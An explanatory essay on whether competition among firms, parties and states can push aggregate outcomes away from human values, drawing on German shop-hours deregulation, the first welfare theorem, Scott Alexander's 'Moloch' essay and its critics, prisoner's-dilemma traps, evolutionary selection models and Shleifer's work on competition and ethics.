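# Whether competition among institutions can drive aggregate outcomes away from human values

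## What does it mean for competition to push outcomes away from human values?

Firms compete for customers, political parties for votes, and states for territory and influence. Since Adam Smith, economists have argued that such competition often benefits people who aren't competing, because sellers have to offer something buyers want. Critics reply that the same pressure can lead a whole society to results that few of its members would choose. Both sides can be right, sometimes about the same case, and much of the dispute is about what counts as a bad result and for whom.

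Suppose a town has ten similar grocers that all close at half past six. One starts to stay open until eight and takes customers from the other nine, so they follow. Households still eat the same amount of food, so most of the evening customers are people who used to shop in the afternoon. Each grocer ends up with its old sales but has to pay for ninety more minutes of wages and lighting. No grocer can return to the old hours alone without losing customers to the rest. The German economist Wolfgang Stützel coined the term "paradox of competition" for cases like this, in which a move gives one firm an advantage only until every other firm copies it.

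Germany later tried something close to it. From November 1996, a new law let shops stay open until 20.00 on weekdays and 16.00 on Saturdays, when most had previously had to close at 18.30 and 14.00. Eurofound's *Studies relaunch debate on further liberalisation of shop opening hours* (1999), a briefing from the EU's agency for living and working conditions, summarises two research institutes' findings from three years later. In one survey, 47% of full-time shop staff said that the longer hours had made it harder to reconcile work with private life, and 9% said that it had become easier. The head of the retailers' association said that longer hours plainly did not automatically raise turnover. He repeated the point after a further Saturday extension: "People won't buy new television sets even if stores give them more time," he said in DW's *Retailers* (2004).

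The German case resembles the town of ten grocers only loosely. Only a third of German shops opened past 18.30 on two or more weekdays, with the share ranging from a quarter of the smallest shops to 99% of the very largest. The claim that longer hours destroyed jobs also looks weak. Eurofound's briefing records a 5.8% fall in retail employment between 1996 and 1999, but that figure cannot separate the law's effect from everything else that happened to German retailing in those years. Studies with a comparison group found that employment rose. *The employment effect of deregulating shopping hours* (Bossler and Oberfichtner, 2017) found that longer weekday hours raised employment in German food shops by about 4%, mostly through part-time work in large shops. *The Effects of Deregulating Retail Operating Hours* estimates a 2.4% gain in retail employment in Italy, where municipalities lifted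 their restrictions at different times. The complaint about lost evenings has better support, though it rests on what staff said about their own lives.

### Institutions, outcomes and values

People use the word "institution" in at least two ways. The economist Douglass North defined institutions as "the rules of the game", which *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* ranks as the most popular and widely cited characterisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* deals mainly with organisations and systems of organisations, which are structures of roles, each with its own tasks and rules, that successive people fill. The second sense is the useful one for questions about competition, because a supermarket chain, unlike a rule of contract law, can lose customers to a rival. An institution here means an organisation with its own rules and resources that continues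 when its members change, such as a firm, party, state agency or church.

Competition is rivalry in which one side's gain is another's loss and who wins depends more on conduct than on luck. The winnings often help the winner win again. For example, a grocer with more customers can afford a second branch, and a party in office can reward its supporters.

The aggregate outcome is the combined effect of many institutions' actions on society, whether or not anyone chose it. In the town of ten grocers, each grocer chose its own hours, and the aggregate outcome is a shopping day that ends at eight, which nobody chose for the town as a whole.

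Human values are, roughly, what people want and what they think good on reflection, and the two can differ. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's "manifest" preferences from their "true" ones, as Qizilbash (2018) explains in *The market, utilitarianism and the corruption argument*. Manifest preferences are those that show in behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or a passing strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning and a state of mind fit for rational choice. A smoker who does not know what smoking does to the lungs has a manifest preference for cigarettes but quite possibly no true preference for them.

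The claim that an outcome has moved "away" from human values therefore means little until the speaker picks a standard. There are three main standards, and longer German shop hours rate differently under each.

Judged by what people currently want, the outcome is mixed. Around 45% of customers in the 1999 survey favoured abolishing the restrictions. About half never used the new evening and Saturday hours, and nearly half of the shop employees would have liked the old hours back. An overall judgment requires deciding how much shoppers' convenience matters relative to employees' free evenings.

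Pareto efficiency avoids that weighing. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Failing this test is a serious fault, because someone could gain at no one's expense, but passing it is only a modest achievement. The standard also can't rank the options in most real policy choices, because each option would be worse for someone. Returning to the old hours, for example, would have pleased many staff but annoyed the people who had got used to shopping at seven.

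Considered judgement is what people would want if they knew the facts and thought the matter through. It comes closest to what most critics of competition have in mind, but it is also the hardest to observe, since sales records show only what people buy. Harsanyi's later list of people's basic desires includes good health, material comfort, friendship, suitable work and an understanding of the world. Few would disagree with the list, but it is too general to settle specific questions such as when a supermarket should close.

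### Mutual loss and unequal advantage

Complaints about competition often run together two claims that need different remedies.

According to the first interpretation, competition leaves all the rivals worse off than an available alternative would. Each of the ten grocers would rather close at half past six if the others did too. Two states in an arms race can be in the same position. Each builds weapons because the other does, but both would prefer to spend less and keep the same balance of power. Some writers call this a multipolar trap, in which each rival gains by giving something up, but all end up worse off when they all do so.

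The second claim is that competition favours rivals with worse values, which can happen even when nothing is wasted. Suppose that nine of the grocers like their evenings free, keep on an elderly assistant who has slowed down, and take a holiday in August. The tenth cares only about opening more branches, so he gladly works late and puts every euro of profit into expansion. In twenty years, without any price war or duplicated effort, he may own most of the shops in town, and his priorities will shape its grocery trade. This is called selection. Institutions with some traits grow, survive or attract imitators more than others, so those traits become common. Selection is not bad in itself, since it also favours the baker with better bread. The worry is about traits that help an institution grow but that people, on reflection, would not want more of.

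The ten grocers can avoid this mutual loss by agreeing to close early. All of them have a reason to agree, since each prefers a common early closing time to a common late one. Keeping the agreement is harder, because each would profit by staying open late while the others closed. A law that fined late closing would solve that problem, and all ten have a reason to support it too.

The grocer who wants only to expand won't sign an agreement unless it offers him something. If nothing is being wasted, any alternative that makes the other nine better off makes him worse off, so he has no reason to sign. All ten might still settle a side issue that costs them money, such as a lawsuit, but that would leave his advantage intact. The nine could also outvote him or persuade the town to cap the number of branches one owner may hold. Unlike a voluntary pact, this would constrain an unwilling rival, so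 somebody would have to decide who may do the constraining and which values count as worse.

Real cases tend to mix the two. German shop workers' unions opposed further liberalisation of shopping hours partly because they expected it to speed up concentration. They argued that large stores, unlike small shops, had the staff and money to trade in the evenings. If they were right, longer hours moved business from small shops to large chains rather than hurting all retailers alike, and the chains would have had little reason to join a pact to close early. Even then, a shopper on a tight budget and a shopkeeper may disagree about whether large chains have worse values than corner shops.

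Competition also affects people other than the competitors. In a price war, every shop earns less than it would if all of them kept prices up, but customers pay less for groceries. An agreement to end the price war would be a cartel, and most countries forbid cartels because they make customers pay more. Staff may still object to a price war. The Irish Times' *MIDNIGHT MADNESS OF 24-HOUR SHOPPING* quotes a German union official who complained that retailers were trying to recover their price-war losses "on the backs of employees".

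Opening hours also affect shops and shoppers differently. Until August 2019, North Dakota required most shops other than grocers to stay closed before noon on Sundays. *Opening Hours and Consumer Behavior* (Donna, Hinnosaar and colleagues, 2025) used location data from phones and other devices to compare store visits in the state with those in its neighbours. Sunday-morning visits rose sharply after the repeal. Some of that business moved from Sunday afternoons, from grocery stores and from shops across the border in Minnesota, as we would expect from the story of the ten grocers. But people also shopped more often overall, and the old restriction had made them worse off. For Walmart stores, the loss to consumers was about the same as if they had all lived 1.7 miles further away.

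Weaker evidence from Germany supports the same conclusion. When the federal government handed power over shop hours to the states in 2006, some states deregulated and others did not. Reddy (2012), in *Price Effects Of Shopping Hours Regulation*, compared the two groups to estimate the effect on groceries. He summarized the results in *Regulating shop opening hours harms both consumers and workers*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank. Grocers' revenue did not change, and prices fell somewhat. This is close to the paradox of competition for the grocers, who stayed open longer for the same revenue, though their customers benefited slightly.

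### The first welfare theorem

The first theorem of welfare economics gives exact conditions under which competition wastes nothing. It concerns a competitive equilibrium, in which prices are such that every consumer buys the bundle of goods she likes best among those she can afford, every firm picks its most profitable production plan, and supply matches demand. Such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient if four conditions hold.

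- Markets are complete: everything that people care about, including goods at later dates and in uncertain circumstances, has a market and a price.
- Everyone has full information about what they are buying and selling.
- There are no externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to a transaction.
- Everyone takes prices as given, because no buyer or seller is large enough to move them.

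The proof needs one more assumption, that people always want at least a little more of something. Let p be the equilibrium prices, x the bundle a person holds in equilibrium, and x′ the bundle the same person would hold under some other allocation. Suppose the other allocation makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

1. For anyone who is better off, x′ must have been too expensive, or she would have bought it. So p·x′ > p·x.
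2. For everyone else, x′ must cost at least as much as x. If it cost less, she could have bought it with money to spare, added a little of something she likes, and done better than she did. So p·x′ ≥ p·x.
3. Add these up over the whole population. At equilibrium prices, the other allocation costs more in total than the equilibrium one.
4. The goods available to consumers are worth what people started with plus what firms add by turning inputs into outputs. Firms have already chosen the plans that add the most value at these prices. No allocation that the economy can produce is worth more.

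The supposed improvement therefore requires more goods than there are, and every real alternative to the equilibrium makes somebody worse off.

Each condition is needed for a particular step. "Or she would have bought it" assumes that she knew what the bundle contained. If smoke from a factory spoils her garden, she could be better off with less smoke even if her own shopping costs no more than before, so the first inequality fails. The sum in the third step leaves out anything that has no price. The fourth step fails for a monopolist that holds back output to keep its price high, because it is not choosing the plan that adds the most value at going prices.

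"Competitive" has a special meaning in this theorem. The firms in the proof hardly compete in the everyday sense, because each can sell as much as it likes at the going price and doesn't need to take customers from the others. The ten grocers are rivals who watch one another, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The grocers' case breaks the conditions in at least two ways. First, a shop that charges the same price at noon and at seven has no separate price for evening opening, so daytime customers help to pay for it. Second, longer hours create an externality, which Burda and Weil include in their model of shop-closing rules in *Blue Laws*. In the model, a shop's output is A·h·f(Y/h), where h is the hours its staff work, Y is the stock it has to sell, and A measures how productive those hours are and can be thought of as the chance of finding a customer. Each shop takes A as given, but A falls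 as the average hours of all shops rise, because the supply of customers is limited. Burda and Weil call this effect "business poaching". A shop that opens longer makes every other shop's hours a little less productive and does not compensate the others.

Their model has a second externality, in leisure. People may value a free evening more when friends and family are free too, so a worker who takes a late shift gives up her own evening and can also reduce the value of other people's. Either externality could in principle justify a closing law. The size of these effects is an empirical question, and Burda and Weil do not try to work out whether such laws do more good than harm.

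No actual economy meets the theorem's strict conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) points out. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that when information is imperfect or markets are incomplete, even a government that knows no more than the traders could generally improve on a competitive equilibrium, though an actual government may well do worse. The everyday case for markets rests on two looser arguments that don't depend on the theorem. Prices pass on information about what people want and what things cost, which no central planner could collect, and the prospect of profit gives people a reason to find out what others will pay for. Markets do both to varying degrees. The theorem is useful as a benchmark because when someone says that competition has produced waste, it should be possible to say which condition failed.

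Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem does not guarantee a fair outcome. An economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient, because giving anything to the others would make the owner worse off. Under the stronger assumptions of the second welfare theorem, a society could reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing wealth and then letting markets work. In practice, governments lack the detailed knowledge this would require, and the taxes they can levy change how people behave.

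The theorem also takes people's wants as given, wherever they come from. It shows that no one's wants could be better satisfied without leaving someone else's less satisfied. But sellers have a stake in what people want, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that markets succeed partly by shifting wants towards whatever is profitable to supply. David George calls this "preference pollution". If he is right, an economy could satisfy people's present wants very well while moving away from what they would choose to want.

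How much this damages the theorem depends on what "better off" means, and Qizilbash distinguishes two readings. If it means getting more of what one prefers, the theorem applies even to the addicted smoker's cigarettes. If it means having a better life, the theorem also requires people's preferences to be informed and rational, and where they are not, even a perfectly competitive market can fail. The economist Robert Sugden instead defends markets for giving people the opportunity to buy whatever they might want and are willing to pay for. His defence holds even if people often want things unwisely, but it does little to answer the objection that competition created those wants.

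## How can competition produce a result that nobody chose?

Competition can lead in at least three ways to a result that nobody chose. Prices may leave out something that people care about. Each rival may make the move that is best for itself, leaving all of them worse off. Or institutions with a harmful habit may grow faster than the rest, even if nobody inside them has noticed the habit. All three can happen at once in a single industry.

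### What prices leave out

The first welfare theorem guarantees an efficient result only when everything people care about has a price. "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, includes a well-known story in which something people care about has no price. Alexander takes the name Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever keeps people locked into systems they all dislike. In his story, fish farms share a lake and pollute one another's water.

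In an invented example, a hundred farms share the lake, and each farm's waste costs every farm, itself included, €10 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs €300 a month. An owner who installs one pays €300 to save himself €10, so nobody does, and every farm loses €1,000 a month. If they all installed filters, each would pay only €300.

Like the ten grocers, all hundred farms have a reason to back a law, in their case one requiring filters. If the waste drifted downstream to a village instead, the farms would lose nothing, and the villagers would need some other way to make them stop.

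Hidden quality causes a different problem. Alexander imagines a coffee plantation that competes fiercely but still has to please its customers. Then the growers discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill without their knowing the cause. Suppose clean coffee costs €5 a kilo to grow and treated coffee €4, and customers would pay €2 more for a kilo that won't make them ill. Clean coffee is then worth the extra €1 it costs to grow. But if nobody can taste the difference, growers who use the pesticide can sell at €4.50, and a clean grower loses money on every kilo at that price. Customers end up with coffee they would have paid to avoid, so the outcome is bad even by what they already want.

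How long this lasts depends on how soon buyers find out. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, a case-by-case answer to Alexander, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that poisons do not keep getting into the coffee. Stuart Armstrong's reply, *Moloch*, points out that a political campaign can sometimes win on appearance alone, but in other cases needs at least some appearance and some substance, because different groups of voters insist on each. Similarly, if coffee customers refuse anything that falls below a minimum on price, taste or safety, a grower can't make up for failing on safety with a very low price, though this only protects qualities that somebody can check.

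Sellers can also profit from wants that buyers would rather not have. Alexander's example is Las Vegas, where many people feel as if they win a little on bets that lose a little on average. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, and a winning $1 bet on a single number pays $35, so the bettor loses about five cents a bet on average. If gamblers compared odds as carefully as shoppers compare prices, rival casinos would have to offer better odds. Where gamblers respond to spectacle instead, casinos spend on spectacle, such as the indoor replicas of Venice and Rome in Las Vegas.

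If we judge by what people want at the moment, the casino can meet every condition of the theorem. The complaint against it is based on considered judgement, and is weak when visitors know the odds and regard the loss as the price of an evening out.

Unequal purchasing power doesn't break any of the theorem's conditions either, but it can also lead an economy to a result that nobody chose. Firms respond to what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want the thing. For example, a dentist with one free hour might have to choose between a rich patient who offers €400 for teeth whitening and a poor one with toothache who can raise €90 for a filling. If he does the filling, he gives up €310. If enough of his rivals do whitening, landlords can raise the rent on dental surgeries to a level that only whitening will cover, and he may have to stop doing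 cheap fillings even if he wants to continue. This can happen without anyone in town deciding that whitening matters more than treating toothache.

Workers can lose their influence in a similar way. In Alexander's story, the plantation has to offer tolerable wages and conditions as long as it needs people to pick the coffee. After a baby boom leaves five applicants for every job, it can offer much less and still fill them all.

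### The multipolar trap

Two firms make the same product, and each can keep or drop a costly safeguard, such as a long safety test. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of euros, with firm A's first.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **A drops it** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A earns 10 by keeping it too and 12 by dropping it. If B drops it, A earns 6 by keeping it and 8 by dropping it. A therefore earns 2 more by dropping the safeguard, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and earn 8 each, although both would have preferred the outcome in which they both keep it and earn 10 each.

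This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice. *Moloch*, a glossary entry by Ruby and Ravid on the Alignment Forum, describes the multipolar trap as a bad Nash equilibrium. In its example, scientists spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another. Together they win no more money than before, and they have less time for science.

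*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that the outlook improves if they are only 95% selfish. A 5% concern for others would be too little in the table above, where a firm that drops the safeguard gains 2 and costs its rival 4. Its owners would keep the safeguard only if they cared about a euro of the rival's profit at least half as much as a euro of their own. On the lake, where a filter costs its owner a net €290 and saves the other farms €990, the owner would have to give their losses a weight of about 29%. A weight of 5% is enough only when the harm to others is at least twenty times the gain. Still, a small amount of goodwill can matter in ways this calculation leaves out, for instance if a few people will take the trouble to expose a firm that has cut corners.

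Firms that compete year after year have a better chance of keeping the safeguard. Suppose each firm keeps it as long as the other always has, and otherwise drops it for good. A firm that drops it first earns 12 that year and 8 in every later year, instead of 10 every year, so it gains 2 once and then loses 2 a year. Keeping the safeguard is better for a firm that values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's, and most firms are more patient than that.

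The arrangement depends on each firm seeing what the other has done, which is hard with a safeguard that customers can't see either. It also fails if both firms know when the last year will be. In that year there is no later cooperation to protect, so both drop the safeguard. Nothing they do the year before can change that, so they drop it then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

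### Alexander's general rule

Alexander thinks many social problems have the same structure as the table. Rivals compete for something, such as profit, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else that people value. Those who make the trade prosper, and those who refuse fall behind or disappear. Once everyone left has made it, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. Then somebody finds another trade. Ruby and Ravid quote Alexander's conclusion that this continues "until all other values that can be traded off have been".

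He illustrates the rule with fourteen cases. In one, parents compete for houses near good schools. A family with two incomes can outbid a family with one, so more parents take a second job, and prices rise. The families end up with much the same houses as before and less time with their children.

Four of the fourteen are milder. Nobody faces ruin, but a better practice that almost everyone would welcome doesn't spread. For example, scientists might all prefer stricter statistical methods, but a researcher who adopts them alone will have fewer striking results to publish. Mowshowitz points out that scientists have since worked together to challenge poor statistics and have raised their standards, so people can escape such traps.

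The other extreme is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty to eat and spend their days making art. Their descendants multiply until the island can feed no more, after which some of each generation starve. Rats that give up art to look for food starve a little less often, and after enough generations no artists remain. Any group that tries to revive art, or to have fewer young, dies out in the same way. Art can disappear without any rat changing its mind, because the artists leave fewer descendants.

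Alexander knows that human societies do not look like this, and he names four things that hold the process back.

Excess resources are one check on this kind of competition. While there is more than enough to go round, a rat that makes art doesn't starve. Alexander regards the present as a period of unusual plenty that may not last. History gives some reason to think that such periods can last a very long time. The historian Bret Devereaux notes in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that the world's population has grown more or less continuously since farming began. Farmers were still spreading into new land when industry changed the basis of production, so after thousands of years humanity had not fully reached the limit that the rats reach in a few generations.

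Physical limits also curb the harm competition does. Exhausted and hungry people work badly, so past a certain point cruelty becomes unprofitable. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slave owners often paid their slaves and let them buy their freedom because this brought in more money. Such a limit doesn't depend on decency, and an employer who found a way around it would have no commercial reason to avoid cruelty.

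The third restraint is that many contests reward people for serving others. A coffee grower has to sell coffee that customers like, and a politician has to win votes. This is the usual argument for competition, and Alexander counts such contests among civilisation's greatest advances. He also thinks the restraint is fragile, because it lasts only while pleasing customers or voters is the best way to win.

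The last restraint is coordination, by which he means enforced agreements. Governments coordinate people through laws, but guilds, religions and groups of students who shun cheats do it too. Alexander expects improving technology to weaken the other three restraints and puts his long-term hopes in coordination. But the enforcers also compete, officials for promotion and parties for votes, so they can fall into traps of their own. He suggests that an absolute monarch would avoid this by having no competitors, but might be a tyrant. This seems to overstate how free monarchs are from competition, since they have to keep their generals and officials loyal or lose the throne.

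### Selection without intent

Selection can change an industry even when its firms, unlike those in the payoff table, don't know what they are doing. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how much order would remain in an economy whose firms acted entirely at random. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long all the travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations moved to another road, the pattern of traffic would change although no driver had changed course.

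In the economic version, a firm that makes money can continue, whatever its reasons for acting as it did, and one that keeps losing money eventually closes. In Alchian's example, wages rise, and every businessman in an industry might truthfully tell a researcher that he had not changed the size of his workforce in response. But firms that happened to use less labour would have lower costs and would survive more often. The average firm would therefore come to use less labour, although no firm had decided to.

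Real firms do think, and Alchian then includes this in his account. Since nobody can be sure what will work, firms copy those that seem to be doing well. They copy imperfectly, and sometimes a mistake turns out to be an improvement that others copy. He compares imitation to heredity in biology, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed the comparison in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, they treat routines, or repeated ways of doing something, as a firm's genes. One such routine is setting a price by adding a fixed percentage to cost. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, explains that large firms mostly leave decisions about prices and output to standard procedures and local bargaining. The people at the top,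 who probably feel the profit motive most strongly, may be far removed from those decisions.

A harmful routine can spread without anyone intending harm. For example, one of a phone company's call centres might have a script that makes it tiresome to cancel a contract. The centre loses fewer customers than the others, so head office adopts its whole training manual as a model of good service. Rivals then hire its managers. Everyone involved may believe that customers stay because the staff are helpful.

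### Two equations for selection

Biologists have a simple formula for how fast selection works, called the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

In a market, xᵢ is the share held by firms of type i, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The growth rate of those firms is fᵢ, and f̄ is the average growth rate of all firms, weighted by market share. A type gains share if it grows faster than average and loses share if it grows more slowly. A type that starts with no share stays at zero, because the equation has no term for new ideas.

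The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, also allows for firms that change their ways:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z measures some trait of a firm, such as how careful it is, and Δz̄ is the change in the market's average z over one period. A firm's growth factor, w, is its size at the end of the period divided by its size at the start, and w̄ is the average growth factor. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and the trait, which is positive if firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster, so the first term gives the change due to selection. In the second term, Δz is the change in the trait within a single firm, and E is an average over all firms, weighted by their size at the start. This term gives the change due to firms changing their own conduct.

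The Price equation is true by algebra for any set of figures, so it can't be evidence that competition does harm. It helps separate two processes that look alike from outside. If an industry has become more careless, either the careless firms have grown or the careful ones have become less careful.

Take a market in which careful firms hold 90% and grow by 3% a period, while careless firms hold 10% and grow by 5%. The careful firms start out nine times as large as the careless ones, and each period multiplies that ratio by 1.03/1.05. The two groups are equal when

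9 × (1.03/1.05)ᵗ = 1, so t = ln 9 / ln(1.05/1.03) ≈ 114.

This takes more than a century if a period is a year, and under ten years if it is a month. Over a century, much besides selection will also have affected the industry. After another 114 periods, the careful firms would be down to 10%.

Firms can lose market share and still grow. In this example the market is growing, and when the shares become equal, the careful firms are about 29 times as large as they were at the start. A customer who wants a careful firm can still find one. In a market that doesn't grow, the same relative advantage would cut the careful firms' sales from 90% of the total to 50%, and some of them would probably close.

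The result depends heavily on how much extra buyers will pay for careful work. If the premium raises the careful firms' growth to 5%, the growth gap disappears and the shares stay at 90% and 10%. If it raises their growth only to 4%, the shares still become equal, but after about 230 periods. If it raises their growth above 5%, the careful firms gain share. But buyers can pay a premium only if they can tell which firms are careful, so hidden quality matters here too.

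Imitation can matter more than differences in growth. If z is 1 for careful firms and 0 for careless firms, z̄ is the careful share. In the first period, selection lowers that share by only 0.17 percentage points. If 1% of careful firms also turn careless each period because they have seen careless firms prosper, the share falls by a further 0.9 points, about five times as much, and the two groups are equal in size after about 37 periods. Switching can also favor the careful group. If 2% of careless firms reformed each period and no careful firm lapsed, the careless group would grow by only 2.9% a period, and its share would shrink.

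### How far the selection argument goes

Selection occurs only if firms differ, their differences last, and those differences affect growth or survival. Any of these conditions can be missing. For example, if a law makes every firm run the same safety test, firms do not differ in that respect, so selection cannot act on it.

Slow processes face a serious problem, because a two-point advantage in yearly growth matters only if careless firms stay careless for decades, through several changes of management. Nelson and Winter's account of routines offers a reason they might. Winter cites an experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan (1994) in which pairs of people had to work together. It supported the idea that organisations store routines in their members' procedural memory, the kind that holds skills such as riding a bicycle. People who work from habit may carry on in the same way long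 after everyone has forgotten the reason. But routines do change, and copying one can lose its harmful part as easily as its useful part.

Luck also weakens the link between how a firm behaves and whether it survives. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, although the game takes no skill. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence that it has done anything right. For any one firm, luck can easily outweigh a two-point difference in growth. Luck tends to average out across thousands of firms, so the difference shows, but it may never average out in an industry with five.

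Milton Friedman made a stronger claim about selection in 1953. He argued that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit, because the market would remove those that did not. If he was right, the market would remove any firm that kept a value that cost it money, which is close to Alexander's rule. Alchian's condition was much weaker. He thought that a firm needs only to make some profit to survive, just as a runner needs only to be faster than the others to win a race, even if they are all loafing. Winter examined Friedman's claim in his doctoral thesis, using simple models of an industry, and found that whether it held depended on several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned.

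*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a model in which profit-maximising firms die out. Each firm has uncertain earnings and goes bankrupt if its capital runs out. Money kept in reserve protects the firm but delays payment to its owners, and each extra euro kept brings less benefit than the one before. A firm that maximises the value of its payouts therefore builds its reserve to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Because the reserve never exceeds that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust it and bankrupt the firm.

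In a simplified example, a firm gains €1 million each month with probability 0.6 and loses €1 million with probability 0.4, and its owners take everything above a reserve of €10 million. Ten losing months in a row will bankrupt it. The chance of that in any given ten months is about 1 in 9,500, but over an unlimited future it is certain to happen. A firm that starts with the same €10 million and pays out nothing has a 98% chance of never going bankrupt.

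No investor would want shares in a firm that never paid out, but Dutta and Radner show that a firm that pays a steady amount below its average earnings also has some chance of lasting for ever. Such a firm can attract investors if its business can earn more than the going rate of return. After a long time, nearly all surviving firms are ones that did not maximise profit. The usual selection argument holds in their model only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, in which case no firm can earn more than the going rate.

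Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, gives a less comforting reason to doubt Friedman. Selection can favour spite when a firm has market power, because the firm can sacrifice some of its own profit to hurt its rivals more. If a large firm floods the market, its profit might fall from 10 to 8 while its rival's falls from 10 to 5. The large firm is then less likely to survive than before, but more likely to survive than its rival, which was maximising profit throughout.

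Theorists have not settled the matter. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, find that markets do select for profit maximisers, but that these markets do not behave in the long run as standard equilibrium models predict. Together these results count against the claim that competition must eliminate everything unprofitable. They do not show that decent firms outlast ruthless ones, since a firm can keep a large reserve and still sell poisoned coffee. Dutta and Radner's result may take a very long time to appear, and they acknowledge that the threat of takeover could force firms to hold less in reserve.

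The reserve in their model is a form of slack, which means resources or freedom beyond what an institution needs to survive. Slack determines how much the trap in the payoff table matters. A firm that keeps the safeguard while its rival drops it earns 6. If it needs 5 to stay in business, it can continue for years, and its owners may accept a smaller profit for the sake of a clear conscience. If it needs 7, it can't stay in business this way, whatever its owners prefer.

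Mowshowitz's main objection to Alexander is that real markets leave plenty of slack. In *Perfect Competition*, the sequel to his first reply, he accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything that doesn't help a firm win. But perfect competition requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information and free entry and exit, and almost no market has all of these. He thinks even a farmers' market, a common textbook example, falls far short. He also notes that most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and people in poor societies usually have some life outside work, none of which one would expect from Alexander's rule.

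He thinks that the expectation of ruthless competition often causes the damage. A firm may drop its safeguard now because it believes it will eventually have to, although it could have afforded to keep it.

Slack can also be negative. Mowshowitz uses the term "super-perfect competition" for markets in which firms lose money and find it hard to leave, such as ride-hailing and, at times, airlines. He compares them to a dollar auction, in which people bid for a one-dollar bill and the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. Someone who has bid 95 cents and hears a bid of a dollar will lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by winning at $1.05, so the bids rise past the value of the prize. Firms end up in this position when too many pay to enter a market, hoping to dominate it later.

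He also argues that extreme competition tends to destroy itself. Institutions without slack stop maintaining equipment, training successors and saving for bad years. When trouble comes they collapse, and others start again in their place. This fits Dutta and Radner's finding that firms with growing reserves last longest, but Mowshowitz offers no measurements, and he exempts a future with very advanced technology and few shocks. The survival of so many good things also doesn't show which of Alexander's four restraints is responsible, and if it is mostly temporary plenty, both writers could be right.

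Slack makes it possible to keep a costly safeguard, but doesn't ensure that anyone will want to. The owner of a firm with €1 million to spare can keep employing an elderly assistant, buy a yacht, or open a branch next door to a rival and sell at a loss until the rival closes.

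## Does competition make firms behave worse?

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition can make owners less willing to keep a costly principle well before their firms can no longer afford it. He assumes that owners value ethical conduct and will pay for more of it when they are richer. When a rival cuts its costs by doing something that most people condemn, it can lower its prices. The other firms have to match those prices, so their owners earn less and become less willing to pay for good conduct, and the practice spreads without anyone becoming greedier.

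Suppose a workshop sells 10,000 pairs of shoes a year at €20. A pair costs €17 to make with adult workers and would cost €15 with children. The owner employs only adults and earns €30,000, when he could earn €50,000 with children. Refusing to hire children therefore costs him two fifths of his possible income. Then his rivals hire children and the price falls to €17.50. He now earns €5,000 and could earn €25,000, so his refusal still costs €20,000, but that is now four fifths of his possible income. If the price drops below €17, he can't employ only adults without losing money.

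Corruption is the second of Shleifer's five cases, after child labour. He distinguishes two kinds of bribe. An importer might pay a customs officer €200 to overlook a €1,000 tariff, or €200 for a permit that should have been free. The tariff bribe saves him money, so he can undercut honest importers until they pay bribes too, and neither he nor the officer has any reason to report it. The permit bribe only adds to his costs, so competition between importers doesn't spread it. Competition between officials can, however, when senior officials auction off posts that honest candidates can't afford.

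Two more cases come from the technology boom that ended shortly before he wrote. A chief executive who could talk up the share price was worth a great deal to shareholders, who could sell near the top or use the overvalued shares to buy other companies. Firms therefore competed to hire such executives even if they added nothing to profits. Flattering accounts also raised the share price, which made it cheaper to raise money, and a company that reported soberly risked being taken over by one that did not. The last case is universities, which run commercial sports programmes, research and online courses because they need the income to compete for staff and students.

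Shleifer judges conduct by whether society condemns it, a standard closer to people's considered judgement than to what they currently buy. He warns that society can be wrong to condemn a practice such as child labour, because some poor families would go hungry without a child's wages. His cases illustrate how competition could spread each practice, but he does not measure how much of it competition caused.

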